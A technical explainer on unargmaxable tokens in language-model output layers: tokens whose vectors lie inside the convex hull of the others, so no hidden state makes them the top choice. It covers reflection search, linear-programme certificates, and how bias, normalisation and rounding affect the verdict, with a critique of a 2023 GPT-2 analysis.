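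The experiment therefore probably used GPT-J's input vectors. If so, its counts describe how GPT-J represents input tokens and aren't evidence of which tokens it can output. The counts would still fit the under-training explanation, because under-trained tokens often have short input vectors, and a short vector rarely scores highest in a random direction. The post's author guessed that GPT had learned not to predict single characters because the tokenizer usually merges them into longer tokens. That guess is about output, so it wouldn't explain a pattern in the input vectors.

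A repeat of the experiment should use the output layer's weights and any bias, and should count the padding rows as possible outputs unless the decoder blocks them. With a bias, the result depends on the hidden state's length as well as its direction, so the search has to vary both.

### Reflecting away from the winning token

A better search uses each failure to choose the next hidden state. The algorithm in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* begins with the own-direction test and continues if the target loses:

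1. Set $h = w_t$, where $t$ is the target.
2. Compute all the logits and find the token $i$ with the highest one. If $i = t$, stop, because $h$ is a witness.
3. Otherwise, replace $h$ using the formula below and return to step 2. Give up after 2,500 rounds.

$$h \leftarrow h - 2\,\frac{(w_t - w_i)\cdot h + (b_t - b_i)}{\|w_t - w_i\|^2}\,(w_t - w_i)$$

The formula reflects $h$ across the boundary where $t$ and $i$ have equal logits. This boundary is flat, and in two dimensions it is a line. When $i$ has the highest logit, $h$ lies on $i$'s side of the boundary, and the formula moves it to its mirror image on $t$'s side. The logit of $t$ then exceeds that of $i$ by exactly as much as it fell short before. If a third token now has the highest logit, the next round reflects $h$ across the boundary between $t$ and that token.

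For E in the toy model, the search begins at (1, 0.8), where A wins. There is no bias, so the quantities in the formula are:

- $w_E - w_A = (-1, 0.8)$
- $(w_E - w_A)\cdot h = -1 + 0.64 = -0.36$
- $\|w_E - w_A\|^2 = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64$

The new hidden state is

$$(1, 0.8) + \frac{0.72}{1.64}(-1, 0.8) \approx (0.561, 1.151)$$

E now leads A by 0.36, but B has overtaken both. In the second round, $w_E - w_B = (2, -1.2)$, its dot product with the new $h$ is about −0.26, and its squared length is 5.44. Reflecting again gives

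$$(0.561, 1.151) + \frac{0.519}{5.44}(2, -1.2) \approx (0.752, 1.037)$$

E has the highest logit there, so the search stops after two reflections. C and D are never in contention:

| Hidden state | A's logit | B's logit | E's logit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 2.000 | 0.600 | 1.640 | A |
| (0.561, 1.151) | 1.122 | 1.741 | 1.482 | B |
| (0.752, 1.037) | 1.504 | 1.322 | 1.581 | E |

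The first reflection overshot, moving $h$ from one side of E's winning range to the other, but it still brought $h$ closer to every hidden state for which E wins. Those states all lie on E's side of the boundary with A, and every point on that side is nearer to the mirror image than to the original $h$. Each later reflection also brings $h$ closer to these states, for the same reason.

If the target's winning region has any width, this steady approach guarantees that the search reaches it in a finite number of rounds, given exact arithmetic and no exact ties along the way. But the search can take very many rounds when the region is narrow, and a tester who doesn't know the region's width cannot tell when to stop.

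When we run the search on D, D loses first to A, then to B, then to C. After three reflections $h$ has moved from (0.2, 0.1) to about (0.206, 0.088), and D is losing to A again. The search never succeeds because D has no winning region. But no number of failed rounds proves this, since a target with a very thin winning region could also fail for many rounds.

### How well reflection works on real models

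Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models. In these models, reflection alone found, for every token it was run on, a hidden state that produces it. This took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so for most tokens the token's own direction was already enough. The result for GPT-2 conflicts with the 2023 post, which a later section discusses.

Translation models were harder to search. Four models from Facebook's AI lab needed more than ten steps per token on average, and even with a limit of 2,500 rounds, the search failed on 426 tokens across the four, including 184 in the English-to-German model. Grivas and colleagues then checked these tokens with a slower, exact method and found that all of them were argmaxable. In some other translation models, the exact method did confirm unargmaxable tokens, so it is worth running when the search fails.

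The difficulty of the search can depend on chance in training. For three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting weights, the exact method had to check 8, 3 and 366 tokens. None of these tokens was unargmaxable.

With random weights, the search needs fewer steps as the vectors gain dimensions. This didn't reliably hold for trained models. Small translation models trained to imitate larger ones were easier to check than the larger models, even when they had only a quarter as many dimensions.

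Rare tokens generally took the most steps. Grivas and colleagues suggest that a network may also have difficulty learning to produce hidden states in a region that reflection has trouble finding, because training is itself a step-by-step search. They did not test this idea. If it is right, a high step count would be a sign that a token is hard for the model to output even though it is argmaxable.

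A tester can quickly run the own-direction test and then reflection on one suspicious token, because each round needs only one multiplication by the unembedding matrix. If reflection fails from the token's own vector, it may still succeed from another starting point, such as $w_t - v$ or a random direction. Testing random hidden states without reflection is unlikely to find a witness that reflection has missed.

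A tester should report each witness with its margin, which is the target's logit minus the next highest logit. Without a bias, doubling $h$ doubles every logit, so margins are only comparable between hidden states after dividing each by the length of its $h$. For E, the hidden state (2, 3) has a margin of 0.11 per unit of length, and the one that reflection found has 0.06. The search stops at the first hidden state that produces the target, and that state may lie close to the edge of the region where the target has the highest logit. A tester should therefore recompute the logits at higher precision before accepting a witness with a very small margin.

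## Proving that no hidden state produces the token

When we ran the reflection search on token D of the five-token toy model, D kept losing to A, B and C in turn. Three numbers prove that the search could never have succeeded. Multiply A's vector by 0.4, B's by 0.325 and C's by 0.275, and add the results:

$$0.4\,(2, 0) + 0.325\,(-1, 2) + 0.275\,(-1, -2) = (0.2, 0.1)$$

D's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of A, B and C, with positive weights that add up to one. For any hidden state, D's logit is therefore the same weighted average of their logits, so it is never larger than the largest of the three.

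### Why a weighted average never wins

The argument works for any vocabulary and any number of dimensions. Suppose that the output layer has no bias and that the target's vector $w_t$ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors:

$$w_t = \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j w_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j = 1$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with a hidden state $h$ gives

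$$w_t \cdot h = \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j\,(w_j \cdot h) \;\le\; \max_{j \neq t}\; w_j \cdot h$$

So some other token always has a logit at least as high as the target's. The proof assumes nothing about $h$, so it covers every hidden state, including all those that prompts can produce.

The target can still tie for the highest logit, but only if every token with a positive weight has that same logit. For D, this happens only at the hidden state (0, 0), where all five logits are zero. But if two tokens have identical vectors, they tie at every hidden state, and the decoder's tie rule determines which of them it can output.

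In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counted the orders in which a set of points can appear when projected onto a line. In a language model, these orders are the token rankings that hidden states can produce. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the count depends only on the number of vectors and their dimension, as long as the vectors have no special alignments. With five tokens and two-dimensional vectors, hidden states can produce 20 of the 120 conceivable rankings. Which 20 depends on the vectors, and in the toy model none of those rankings puts D first.

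*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) applied this geometry to language models and proved that a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull is never more probable than every word on the hull. In the paper's example, "America" is almost certain to follow "the United States of", but the model cannot give it a high probability if the word's vector lies inside the hull. Rare words often have short vectors, which can place them there.

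### How probable an unargmaxable token can be

At every hidden state, some other token is at least as probable as an unargmaxable token. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so the unargmaxable token's probability is never above one half at any temperature.

The averaging weights give a tighter limit. By the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means,

$$\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j} \;\ge\; \sum_{\lambda_j > 0} \lambda_j\,\frac{e^{z_j}}{\lambda_j} \;\ge\; \prod_{\lambda_j > 0} \left(\frac{e^{z_j}}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\lambda_j} = e^{z_t + H}$$

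where $H = -\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j$ is the entropy of the weights. The target's probability is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the total over all tokens, so

$$p_t \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{H}}$$

For D, $H$ is about 1.09 and the limit is about 25%. The limit falls as the weights spread over more tokens, and is 0.1% with 1,000 equal weights. A token's probability can come close to one half only if its vector is nearly the same as one other token's.

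A decoder that samples can still pick the token. At temperature 1, the hidden state (0.2, 0.1) gives A a probability of 27%, E 24%, D 19%, B 18% and C 12%. Scaling the hidden state by ten, to (2, 1), cuts D's probability to about 2%. Demeter and colleagues show that the probability of a token inside the hull approaches zero as the hidden state gets longer.

### Stating the question as a linear programme

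For D, we can find the weights by solving three equations, one for each coordinate and one for the sum of the weights. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and infinitely many sets of weights may be possible. Demeter and colleagues tried computing the whole convex hull with Quickhull, a standard algorithm, to see which vectors lie inside it. They found this too slow to be practical above ten dimensions, because a hull in many dimensions can have an enormous number of faces.

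Testing a single token doesn't require the whole hull. The target has the highest logit when it beats each of the other tokens:

$$(w_t - w_j) \cdot h > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

Each inequality restricts $h$ to one side of a flat boundary. The question is whether any $h$ is on the right side of all the boundaries. For D, with $h = (x, y)$, three of the four inequalities are:

| D has to beat | Inequality |
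|---|---|
| A | $-1.8x + 0.1y > 0$ |
| B | $1.2x - 1.9y > 0$ |
| C | $1.2x + 2.1y > 0$ |

This is a *linear programme*, a problem in which every constraint is a linear inequality and the quantity to maximise, if there is one, is also linear. Mature software exists for solving such problems. Solvers cannot handle a strict "greater than", but if there is no bias, the tester can replace "greater than 0" with "at least 1", because if some $h$ satisfies the original inequalities, a large enough multiple of it satisfies the new ones.

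*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* uses a version that also measures how much room the target has. The solver looks for the largest ball that fits inside the region where the target wins. The centre of this ball is the region's *Chebyshev centre*:

$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_j - w_t)\cdot h + r\,\|w_j - w_t\| \le b_t - b_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

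with every coordinate of $h$ between −100 and 100. The target's lead over token $j$, divided by $\|w_t - w_j\|$, is the distance from $h$ to the boundary where the two tokens tie. The constraint therefore keeps $h$ at least $r$ away from every such boundary. If the solver finds a positive $r$, then $h$ is a witness, and it can move by any amount less than $r$, in any direction, without another token overtaking the target.

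In the toy model, A's largest ball has a radius of about 81. E's has a radius of about 8.2 and a centre near (69.5, 100). D has no ball. The radii depend on the limit of 100, because without a bias the winning regions keep widening as $h$ gets longer. Each radius reflects only the region's narrowest direction, so a region with a small radius may extend much further in others.

### What the solver returns when there is no solution

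To see why D's inequalities have no solution, multiply the one for A by 0.4, the one for B by 0.325 and the one for C by 0.275, then add them up. The $x$ terms cancel:

$$0.4(-1.8) + 0.325(1.2) + 0.275(1.2) = 0$$

The $y$ terms cancel too:

$$0.4(0.1) + 0.325(-1.9) + 0.275(2.1) = 0$$

What remains is $0 > 0$. Any $h$ that satisfied all three inequalities would make this true, so no such $h$ exists.

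The multipliers are the same numbers as the averaging weights because every linear programme has a partner, called its *dual*. Here, one programme solves for a hidden state and its dual solves for averaging weights. Gordan's theorem (1873) guarantees that exactly one of the two has a solution, so every token has either a hidden state where it strictly wins or a set of weights proving that no such state exists.

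The weights are the certificate. Many solvers can return them along with the message that a programme has no solution. Someone who doesn't trust the solver can check them in four steps:

1. Confirm that no weight is negative and that the target itself has no weight.
2. Confirm that the weights add up to one.
3. Multiply each token's vector by its weight, and add up the results.
4. Compare the sum with the target's vector.

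The check is quick because a certificate needs at most one more token than the vectors have dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, that is at most 769 of its more than 50,000 tokens, and the check takes fewer than 600,000 multiplications.

The same check shows why some hidden state can produce E. Solving the equations used for D, this time for E, gives weights of about 0.667 on A, 0.367 on B and −0.033 on C. The negative weight puts E just outside the triangle formed by A, B and C. D lies inside that triangle, so no weighted average that includes D can equal E either.

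### Output layers with a bias

Where the output layer has a bias, the target has to satisfy

$$(w_t - w_j) \cdot h + (b_t - b_j) > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

Doubling $h$ no longer doubles the target's lead, so the tester can't require a lead of 1. The Chebyshev form works with or without a bias. The certificate has an additional condition:

$$\sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j w_j = w_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j b_j \ge b_t$$

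The weighted average of the other tokens' vectors must equal the target's vector, and the same weighted average of their biases must be at least the target's bias. The weighted average of their logits is then at least as high as the target's logit for every hidden state, so the earlier proof and the limit on the token's probability still hold.

Suppose we give D a bias of 0.5 and leave the others at zero. At the hidden state (0, 0), D's logit is 0.5 and every other logit is 0, so D wins. The old weights still reproduce D's vector, but the certificate fails because the averaged bias is 0, below D's 0.5. If we also give A a bias of 2, the averaged bias rises to 0.8 and the certificate is valid again.

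Demeter and colleagues argue that a bias can only change the effect by a constant factor and that words inside the hull remain limited. D's bias of 0.5 is a counterexample, since the factor can be large enough to rank a word inside the hull first when the hidden state is short. The biases in the model they examined were small, averaging −0.13 for the words they classified as inside the hull and 0.02 for the others, so they tended to put the inside words at a slight further disadvantage.

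If hidden states can be arbitrarily long, a bias cannot make a token at a corner of the hull impossible to output, because for a long enough hidden state in the right direction, the dot products outweigh any fixed bias. Real hidden states have a limited length, which the next section takes into account.

### Could a stronger solver have found a hidden state?

The 2023 post on GPT-2's weights used a linear programme to decide which tokens were unspeakable. In the comments, a reader asked how likely a far better optimiser would be to find a hidden state that this one had missed. This would be a serious objection if the post had used reflection or random sampling instead.

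A linear programme is different because any local optimum is also a global one. If two hidden states both satisfy the inequalities, so does every point on the line between them, and the quantity to maximise is linear. Moving straight from any hidden state towards a better one therefore improves the result from the first step, so when no small step helps, the solver has found the maximum.

Comparing a hidden state with a set of averaging weights also limits how far each can be from the best possible. Without a bias, the largest lead that the target can have over its strongest rival, among hidden states of length 1, equals the distance from the target's vector to the convex hull of the others. The lead at any such hidden state is a lower limit for this number, and the distance from the target's vector to any weighted average of the others is an upper limit. For E, the hidden state (2, 3), scaled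 to length 1, gives a lead of 0.111. Averaging A and B with weights of 0.646 and 0.354 gives a point about (0.938, 0.708), which is 0.111 away from E. The two limits are equal, so no hidden state of length 1 can give E a larger lead.

The computed weights reproduce the target's vector only to a certain number of decimal places, and a solver accepts small violations of its constraints, so the result may be wrong when a token lies extremely close to the surface of the hull. A tester can also give the solver the wrong problem, for example by loading an untied model's input vectors instead of its output vectors, or by leaving out a bias.

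### The first counts came from an approximate test

Demeter and his co-authors considered an exact search over hidden states computationally infeasible, so they approximated it. A hidden state that points from the target's vector towards another token's vector gives that other token a higher logit, and so do hidden states in nearly the same direction. Their test rules out a range of directions around each such direction, in steps of 1/256 of a circle. If no direction remains, the test classifies the target as inside the hull.

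The test could be compared with an exact hull only in low dimensions. On the first 10 dimensions of a 100-dimensional model, nearly every word that the test classified as inside the hull was inside, but the test found only 68% of the words inside the hull. A proof must cover every case, and the high precision applies only to those 10 dimensions.

They applied the test to two kinds of recurrent network, an architecture that preceded today's transformers. One was AWD-LSTM, and the other was Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS), which averages the output of several softmax functions. They trained both on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For the 500 highest-scoring words in each class, they averaged the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text:

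| Model | Dimensions | Words classified as inside | Average peak probability, inside | Average peak probability, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

Short vectors don't fully explain the large gap between the two classes. In the 100-dimensional MoS model, words inside the hull reached an average of 1.4%, while words outside it with vectors of similar length reached 4.1%. A model based on counts of three-word sequences, which has no output vectors and therefore no hull, gave the inside words much higher probabilities in most of the comparisons.

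The word counts are less reliable. Demeter and colleagues set the range of excluded directions to the smallest value that would classify at least 1,000 words as inside the hull, so the test had to report at least 1,000 such words in every model, whatever the true number was. The last row of the table is also suspicious because its average peak of 40% is close to one half, the limit for each softmax in the mixture, apart from the effect of small biases. Words that are truly inside the hull would get that close to the limit only if each one's vector nearly coincided with the vector of a single other word. The test therefore probably misclassified many words in the 200-dimensional model.

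### An exact check of 150 models

Grivas and colleagues made an exact check practical by running the reflection search first, then using Gurobi, a commercial solver, to solve the Chebyshev linear programme for each remaining token. The linear programme alone was too slow for whole vocabularies. Together, the two methods checked all 150 models in three days on one 12-core processor.

| Models | Number checked | Dimensions | Models with unargmaxable tokens |
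|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7 | 768 or 1,024 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| Facebook translation models | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |

The result for the seven language models came from reflection alone, so it doesn't depend on the solver. However, only one of the seven, the smallest GPT-2, is a text generator. The other six are versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text rather than continue it.

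Thirteen Helsinki models had unargmaxable tokens, ranging from 1 in the Spanish-to-Arabic model to 184 in the Arabic-to-English one. Together they had more than 400 different unargmaxable tokens, of which 307 were single characters. Most of the others were noise, such as strings of accented letters. Only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti" and "Предварительны", the beginning of a Russian word for "preliminary".

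Both stems were accidents of tokenization. The tokenizer usually splits the Russian word differently, and the capitalised piece occurred only once. "erecti" came from misspellings and rare clinical terms. The models can still write such words with other tokens, so Grivas and his co-authors expect little effect on translation quality. They left out tokens with digits, punctuation or characters from outside the target language's script, so the full vocabularies may contain more unargmaxable tokens.

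For some tokens, the solver proved only that no hidden state with every coordinate within the limit of 100 produces them. In the Arabic-to-English model, reflection failed to find a hidden state for only 40 tokens, yet 184 are reported as impossible to produce. For at least 144 of these, the search had apparently found a hidden state that produces the token, but with a coordinate beyond the limit. The Helsinki models have a bias term, so the limit can change the verdict.

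The models differed in too many ways for the study to isolate a cause, but the affected tokens were mostly rare. The results apply only to greedy decoding. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities. Beam search can keep a token that ranks second at one step, so an unargmaxable token might still appear in a translation.

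### Larger vocabularies and wider hidden states

Current models have output layers much larger than GPT-2's. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 output vectors and Qwen3-8B has 151,936, all with 4,096 dimensions. More tokens mean more vectors that could surround any given one, but more dimensions give it more directions in which to stick out.

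With random vectors, a modest number of dimensions is usually enough to make every token argmaxable. In a simulation with 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues likewise note that random points in high dimensions tend all to be corners of their convex hull, even when there are far more points than dimensions. Basri and Jacobs (2026) go further in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showing that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large group of top tokens.

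Trained vectors are not random, though, and the number of dimensions alone doesn't show whether every token can be produced. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a construction in which two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary. If all the vectors lie at different points on a circle, each token gets the highest logit when the hidden state points towards its vector. But the Helsinki models had 512 dimensions, far more than the 30 that sufficed in the simulation, and some of their tokens were still unargmaxable. Under-trained tokens are the obvious candidates, because their vectors are similar and one can easily end up between the others.

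Later checks of trained models agree with the result for GPT-2. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran Grivas's code on two other transformer language models and found no unargmaxable token in either, and Pappalardo's full-precision result for Llama-3.2-1B is consistent with this. These models are small by current standards. For models with 4,096 or more dimensions, the geometry of random points makes unargmaxable tokens seem unlikely, but only a test of the actual weights can rule them out.

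This test is practical for a single suspicious token. Finlayson and his co-authors solved linear programmes to check whether a hidden state could produce a given ranking of the top $k$ tokens in Olmo 3 8B, an open model from 2025 with 100,352 output vectors of 4,096 dimensions. With $k = 1$, this is the test for an unargmaxable token, and the number of inequalities is about the same for any $k$. Each programme took two to three minutes with a commercial solver. At that speed, testing the whole vocabulary would take between 139 and 209 days on one machine, so a full check still needs a fast search first.

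For a closed model, the tester may not need the weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* points out that the set of logits a model can produce is enough to identify its unargmaxable tokens, and that a user can reconstruct this set from a hosted model's outputs. This works because the averaging weights that reproduce the target's vector in the certificate still reproduce it after the same invertible linear map is applied to all the output vectors. The tester can therefore use a version of the unembedding matrix in unknown coordinates and get the same results as with the original.

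This route requires the service to reveal precise token probabilities, which Finlayson and colleagues describe as increasingly rare. They show that token rankings alone are enough to reconstruct the output layer approximately. In their experiments with Pythia 70M, a small open model, the reconstruction was too coarse to reproduce the model's rankings. Such an approximation may help identify suspicious tokens, but proving that no hidden state produces a token requires the original model's exact weights or something equivalent to them.

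## How normalisation, bias terms and rounding change the verdict

A linear programme gives the right answer only if its constraints match the model. The 2023 post on GPT-2's weights reached very different results as its author changed the constraints. The author ran a linear programme on each printable token that had failed the own-direction test, then repeated the run on GPT-2 XL after noticing a forgotten bias term:

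| Model | Bias term | Printable tokens tested | Judged unspeakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | Left out | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Left out | 33 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Included | 33 | 33 |

The four XL tokens in the first run were " pione", " unintention", "Orderable" and "Nitrome". The second run added the other 29. The author later warned that a bug had probably inflated the number of unspeakable tokens, and that warning applies to these counts.

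*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* reports a winning hidden state for every GPT-2 token, but only for the smallest version. That result conflicts with the 11 verdicts in the first row of the table and doesn't cover GPT-2 XL.

### Two flaws in the 2023 code

The post's author never named the bug, so the diagnosis here is an inference from the code printed in the post. For a target $t$, the code solves this programme:

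$$\text{maximise } w_t \cdot h \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_j - w_t)\cdot h \le -10^{-7} \ \text{ for every token } j, \quad -1 \le h_i \le 1$$

The programme requires the target's score to exceed every token's score, including its own, by at least $10^{-7}$, and each coordinate of the hidden state to stay between −1 and 1. When $j = t$, the left side is zero and the constraint becomes $0 \le -10^{-7}$, which is false for any hidden state. The programme therefore has no solution for any target token, whether or not the model can output it.

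It still returned answers because solvers tolerate small errors. *Feasibility and optimality*, part of the manual for the open-source solver HiGHS, explains that floating-point arithmetic cannot always satisfy constraints exactly, so HiGHS accepts violations of up to $10^{-7}$ by default. SciPy's *linprog(method='highs')*, the documentation for the function the post's code calls, lists the same default. The impossible constraint therefore passes with a margin of $1.00 \times 10^{-7}$ and fails with one of $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$.

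The post reports this cut-off for " externalTo". The solver found no solution at the larger margin, and at the smaller one it returned a hidden state where " exting" had a very slightly higher logit than " externalTo". The author took this as proof that no hidden state produces " externalTo". If the diagnosis is right, an ordinary token like " the" would have the same cut-off.

The second flaw is that the programme maximises the target's logit instead of its lead over the other tokens, so the solution it finds can be a tie. In the five-token toy model, with no bias and the same limits of ±1, the highest logit that token E can have without losing is 1.6, at the hidden state (0.8, 1), where A's logit is also 1.6. At (0.667, 1), E's logit is only 1.47, but it is 0.13 higher than A's and B's.

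The same thing happens in GPT-2 whenever the target loses at the corner of the box where its own logit is highest. The solver then moves as close to that corner as the constraints allow, and stops where at least one rival's logit is within $10^{-7}$ of the target's. The author judged each token by checking which one had the highest logit at the solver's answer. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 16 and 32 are about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ apart, so rounding could determine the result for logits of that size.

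Both flaws have simple remedies. The tester can leave out the target's own row and maximise the lead $m$ directly:

$$\text{maximise } m \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_t - w_j)\cdot h + b_t - b_j \ge m \ \text{ for every other token } j$$

with limits on $h$ as before. This programme always has a solution, because $m$ can be zero or negative. The tester can then compare the size of the lead with the solver's tolerance, instead of relying on a message that the programme is infeasible.

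Adding the bias alone cannot explain the jump from 4 to 33 in GPT-2 XL, because a long enough hidden state outweighs any fixed bias. The jump must therefore come from the limit of ±1, the flaws in the code, or mistakes among the first 29 "speakable" verdicts.

The post does not include the revised code. If the author added the bias only when checking the solver's answers, almost every token would have failed, because those answers were within $10^{-7}$ of a tie, which even a small difference in bias would break.

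### What the final normalisation allows

A model's hidden states cannot be arbitrarily long or short, because the final normalisation sets their length. *Further Comments*, a page of notes for users of TransformerLens, the open-source library behind the post's code, breaks LayerNorm into four steps:

1. Subtract the average of the vector's entries from each entry.
2. Divide by the root mean square of the result.
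3. Multiply each entry by its own learned scale.
4. Add a learned shift to each entry.

After the first step, the entries add up to zero, which confines the vector to a flat subspace with one dimension fewer (a hyperplane). After the second, the vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write the set of possible outputs as

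$$h = \gamma \odot s + \beta, \qquad \|s\| = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = 0$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of scales, $\beta$ is the vector of shifts, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The possible vectors $s$ form a circle when $s$ has three entries, and are just (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when it has two. In the smallest GPT-2, $s$ has 768 entries and its length is always about 27.7. In GPT-2 XL, it has 1,600 entries and its length is always 40.

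Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives

$$w_t \cdot h + b_t = v_t \cdot s + c_t, \qquad v_t = \gamma \odot w_t, \qquad c_t = b_t + w_t \cdot \beta$$

So the scale changes the token vectors and the shift acts as a bias, even if the output layer has none. Absorbing both into the output layer is called folding, and TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module does it by default. GPT-2's output layer has no bias of its own, so the term mistakenly left out of the post was probably $w_t \cdot \beta$.

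With a bias term, limits of ±1 exclude nearly every hidden state that GPT-2 can have. The squares of $d$ entries between −1 and 1 add up to $d$ only if every entry is 1 or −1, so the box touches the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ only at its corners. To contain the whole sphere, the box needs limits of ±$\sqrt{d}$, which is about ±27.7 for the smallest GPT-2 and ±40 for GPT-2 XL.

Folding can also change the result of the own-direction test. A reader commented on Rumbelow and Watkins's original post that GPT's folded output vectors differ from its input vectors even though the model is tied. The lengths of the two vectors were closely related for most tokens, but rare tokens deviated greatly. The choice of vector therefore matters most for the tokens most likely to be under suspicion. The convex hull test is less sensitive to folding because, if no scale is zero, multiplying by $\gamma$ is an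 invertible linear map, so a vector inside the hull stays inside.

### When only the direction matters

RMSNorm, which the Llama models and many other recent ones use, does not subtract the mean and usually has no shift. The vector $s$ can then point in any direction and always has length $\sqrt{d}$. If the output layer has no bias either, this length does not affect which token scores highest. Any hidden state that the plain linear programme finds can be rescaled to the right length without changing the highest-scoring token, so for these models the plain test is exact if we consider only the last layer.

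The same is true of a LayerNorm without a shift, provided that the tester first subtracts from each $v_t$ the average of its own entries. This centring accounts for the dimension that LayerNorm removes. Without it, the test would wrongly report that a token can win if its vector lies outside the hull only in that dimension.

Centring the vectors of an RMSNorm model deletes a direction that the model can use, which could produce a false proof that a token is impossible. TransformerLens advises users to switch off both centring and bias folding for RMSNorm models. A tester who loads a model through a library should therefore check whether the library has made either change to the weights.

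### When the length matters too

With a bias term, some tokens can have the highest logit only when the hidden state has certain lengths. Grivas and colleagues explain this by counting the token rankings that hidden states can produce. For five tokens in two dimensions, a bias raises the number from 20 to 46. Of these, 20 fill unbounded regions, so they remain possible however long the hidden state is. The other 26 fill bounded regions, so a hidden state that is too long cannot produce them.

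Suppose the toy model ends with an RMSNorm whose two scales are equal. Every hidden state then has the same length, which is about 1.41 if both scales are 1, and 6 if both are about 4.24. Now give E a bias of −0.5 and leave the other biases at zero. To win, E needs a lead of more than 0.5 from the dot products alone:

$$-x + 0.8y > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2x - 1.2y > 0.5$$

E beats A when the first inequality holds and beats B when the second holds. C and D don't prevent E from winning here. The shortest hidden state that reaches both limits is (2.5, 3.75), where E, A and B all have a logit of 5. Its length is about 4.5, so E can win only when the hidden state is longer than that.

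A bias can also give a token an upper limit. In the previous section, D won at (0, 0) when it had a bias of 0.5 and the others had none. D's winning region is a small polygon around that point, and its farthest corner is only about 0.49 away. The usual tests get several of these cases wrong:

| | E with a bias of −0.5 | D with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths at which it can win | Above 4.5 | Below 0.49 |
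| Verdict with no limit on $h$ | Can win | Can win |
| Verdict with limits of ±1 | Cannot win | Can win |
| True answer at length 1.41 | Cannot win | Cannot win |
| True answer at length 6 | Can win | Cannot win |

Without any limits, the programme classifies E as a possible output even if the model's hidden states always have length 1.41. Setting limits of ±1 makes it classify E as impossible even if the hidden states have length 6, although at that length the hidden state (3.33, 4.99) gives E a logit of 6.82, compared with 6.66 for A and B.

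Grivas and colleagues limited the hidden-state coordinates to ±100 and checked this choice on two translation models with unargmaxable tokens. They ran 10 million sentence pairs through each model, feeding in the reference translations, and recorded the coordinates. These ranged from −57.5 to 58.9 in the Bulgarian-to-English model and from −95.4 to 94.4 in the English-to-Russian one. No coordinate exceeded the limit, but the second model came close, and another sentence might produce a larger value.

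When a LayerNorm feeds the output layer directly, the tester can calculate a limit on each coordinate of the hidden state instead of measuring it. No entry of the normalised vector $s$ can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, so for any prompt, the absolute value of coordinate $i$ is at most $|\gamma_i|\sqrt{d-1} + |\beta_i|$.

### An exact test at a fixed length

Limits on each coordinate still allow hidden states of the wrong length. A linear programme cannot include the sphere as a constraint because the sphere is curved, but an exact test is possible because the winning region is convex. The region therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points. If one endpoint has length less than $\sqrt{d}$ and the other has length greater than $\sqrt{d}$, some point on the segment has length exactly $\sqrt{d}$.

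Conversely, if the target strictly wins at some point on the sphere, it still wins when that point moves slightly inwards or outwards. The target can therefore win on the sphere if and only if its winning region contains points both inside and outside the sphere. The tester can check this using the folded vectors $v_t$ and biases $c_t$. For LayerNorm, the entries of $s$ must also add up to zero.

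To check whether the winning region contains a vector shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, the tester finds the shortest vector in the region. This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle. If the region is empty or its shortest vector has length at least $\sqrt{d}$, the target never wins.

To find a point outside the sphere, the tester first looks for a direction in which the target's lead over every other token stays the same or grows. If such a direction exists and the target's region isn't empty, the region is unbounded, so it extends outside the sphere. The tester can check this with a linear programme.

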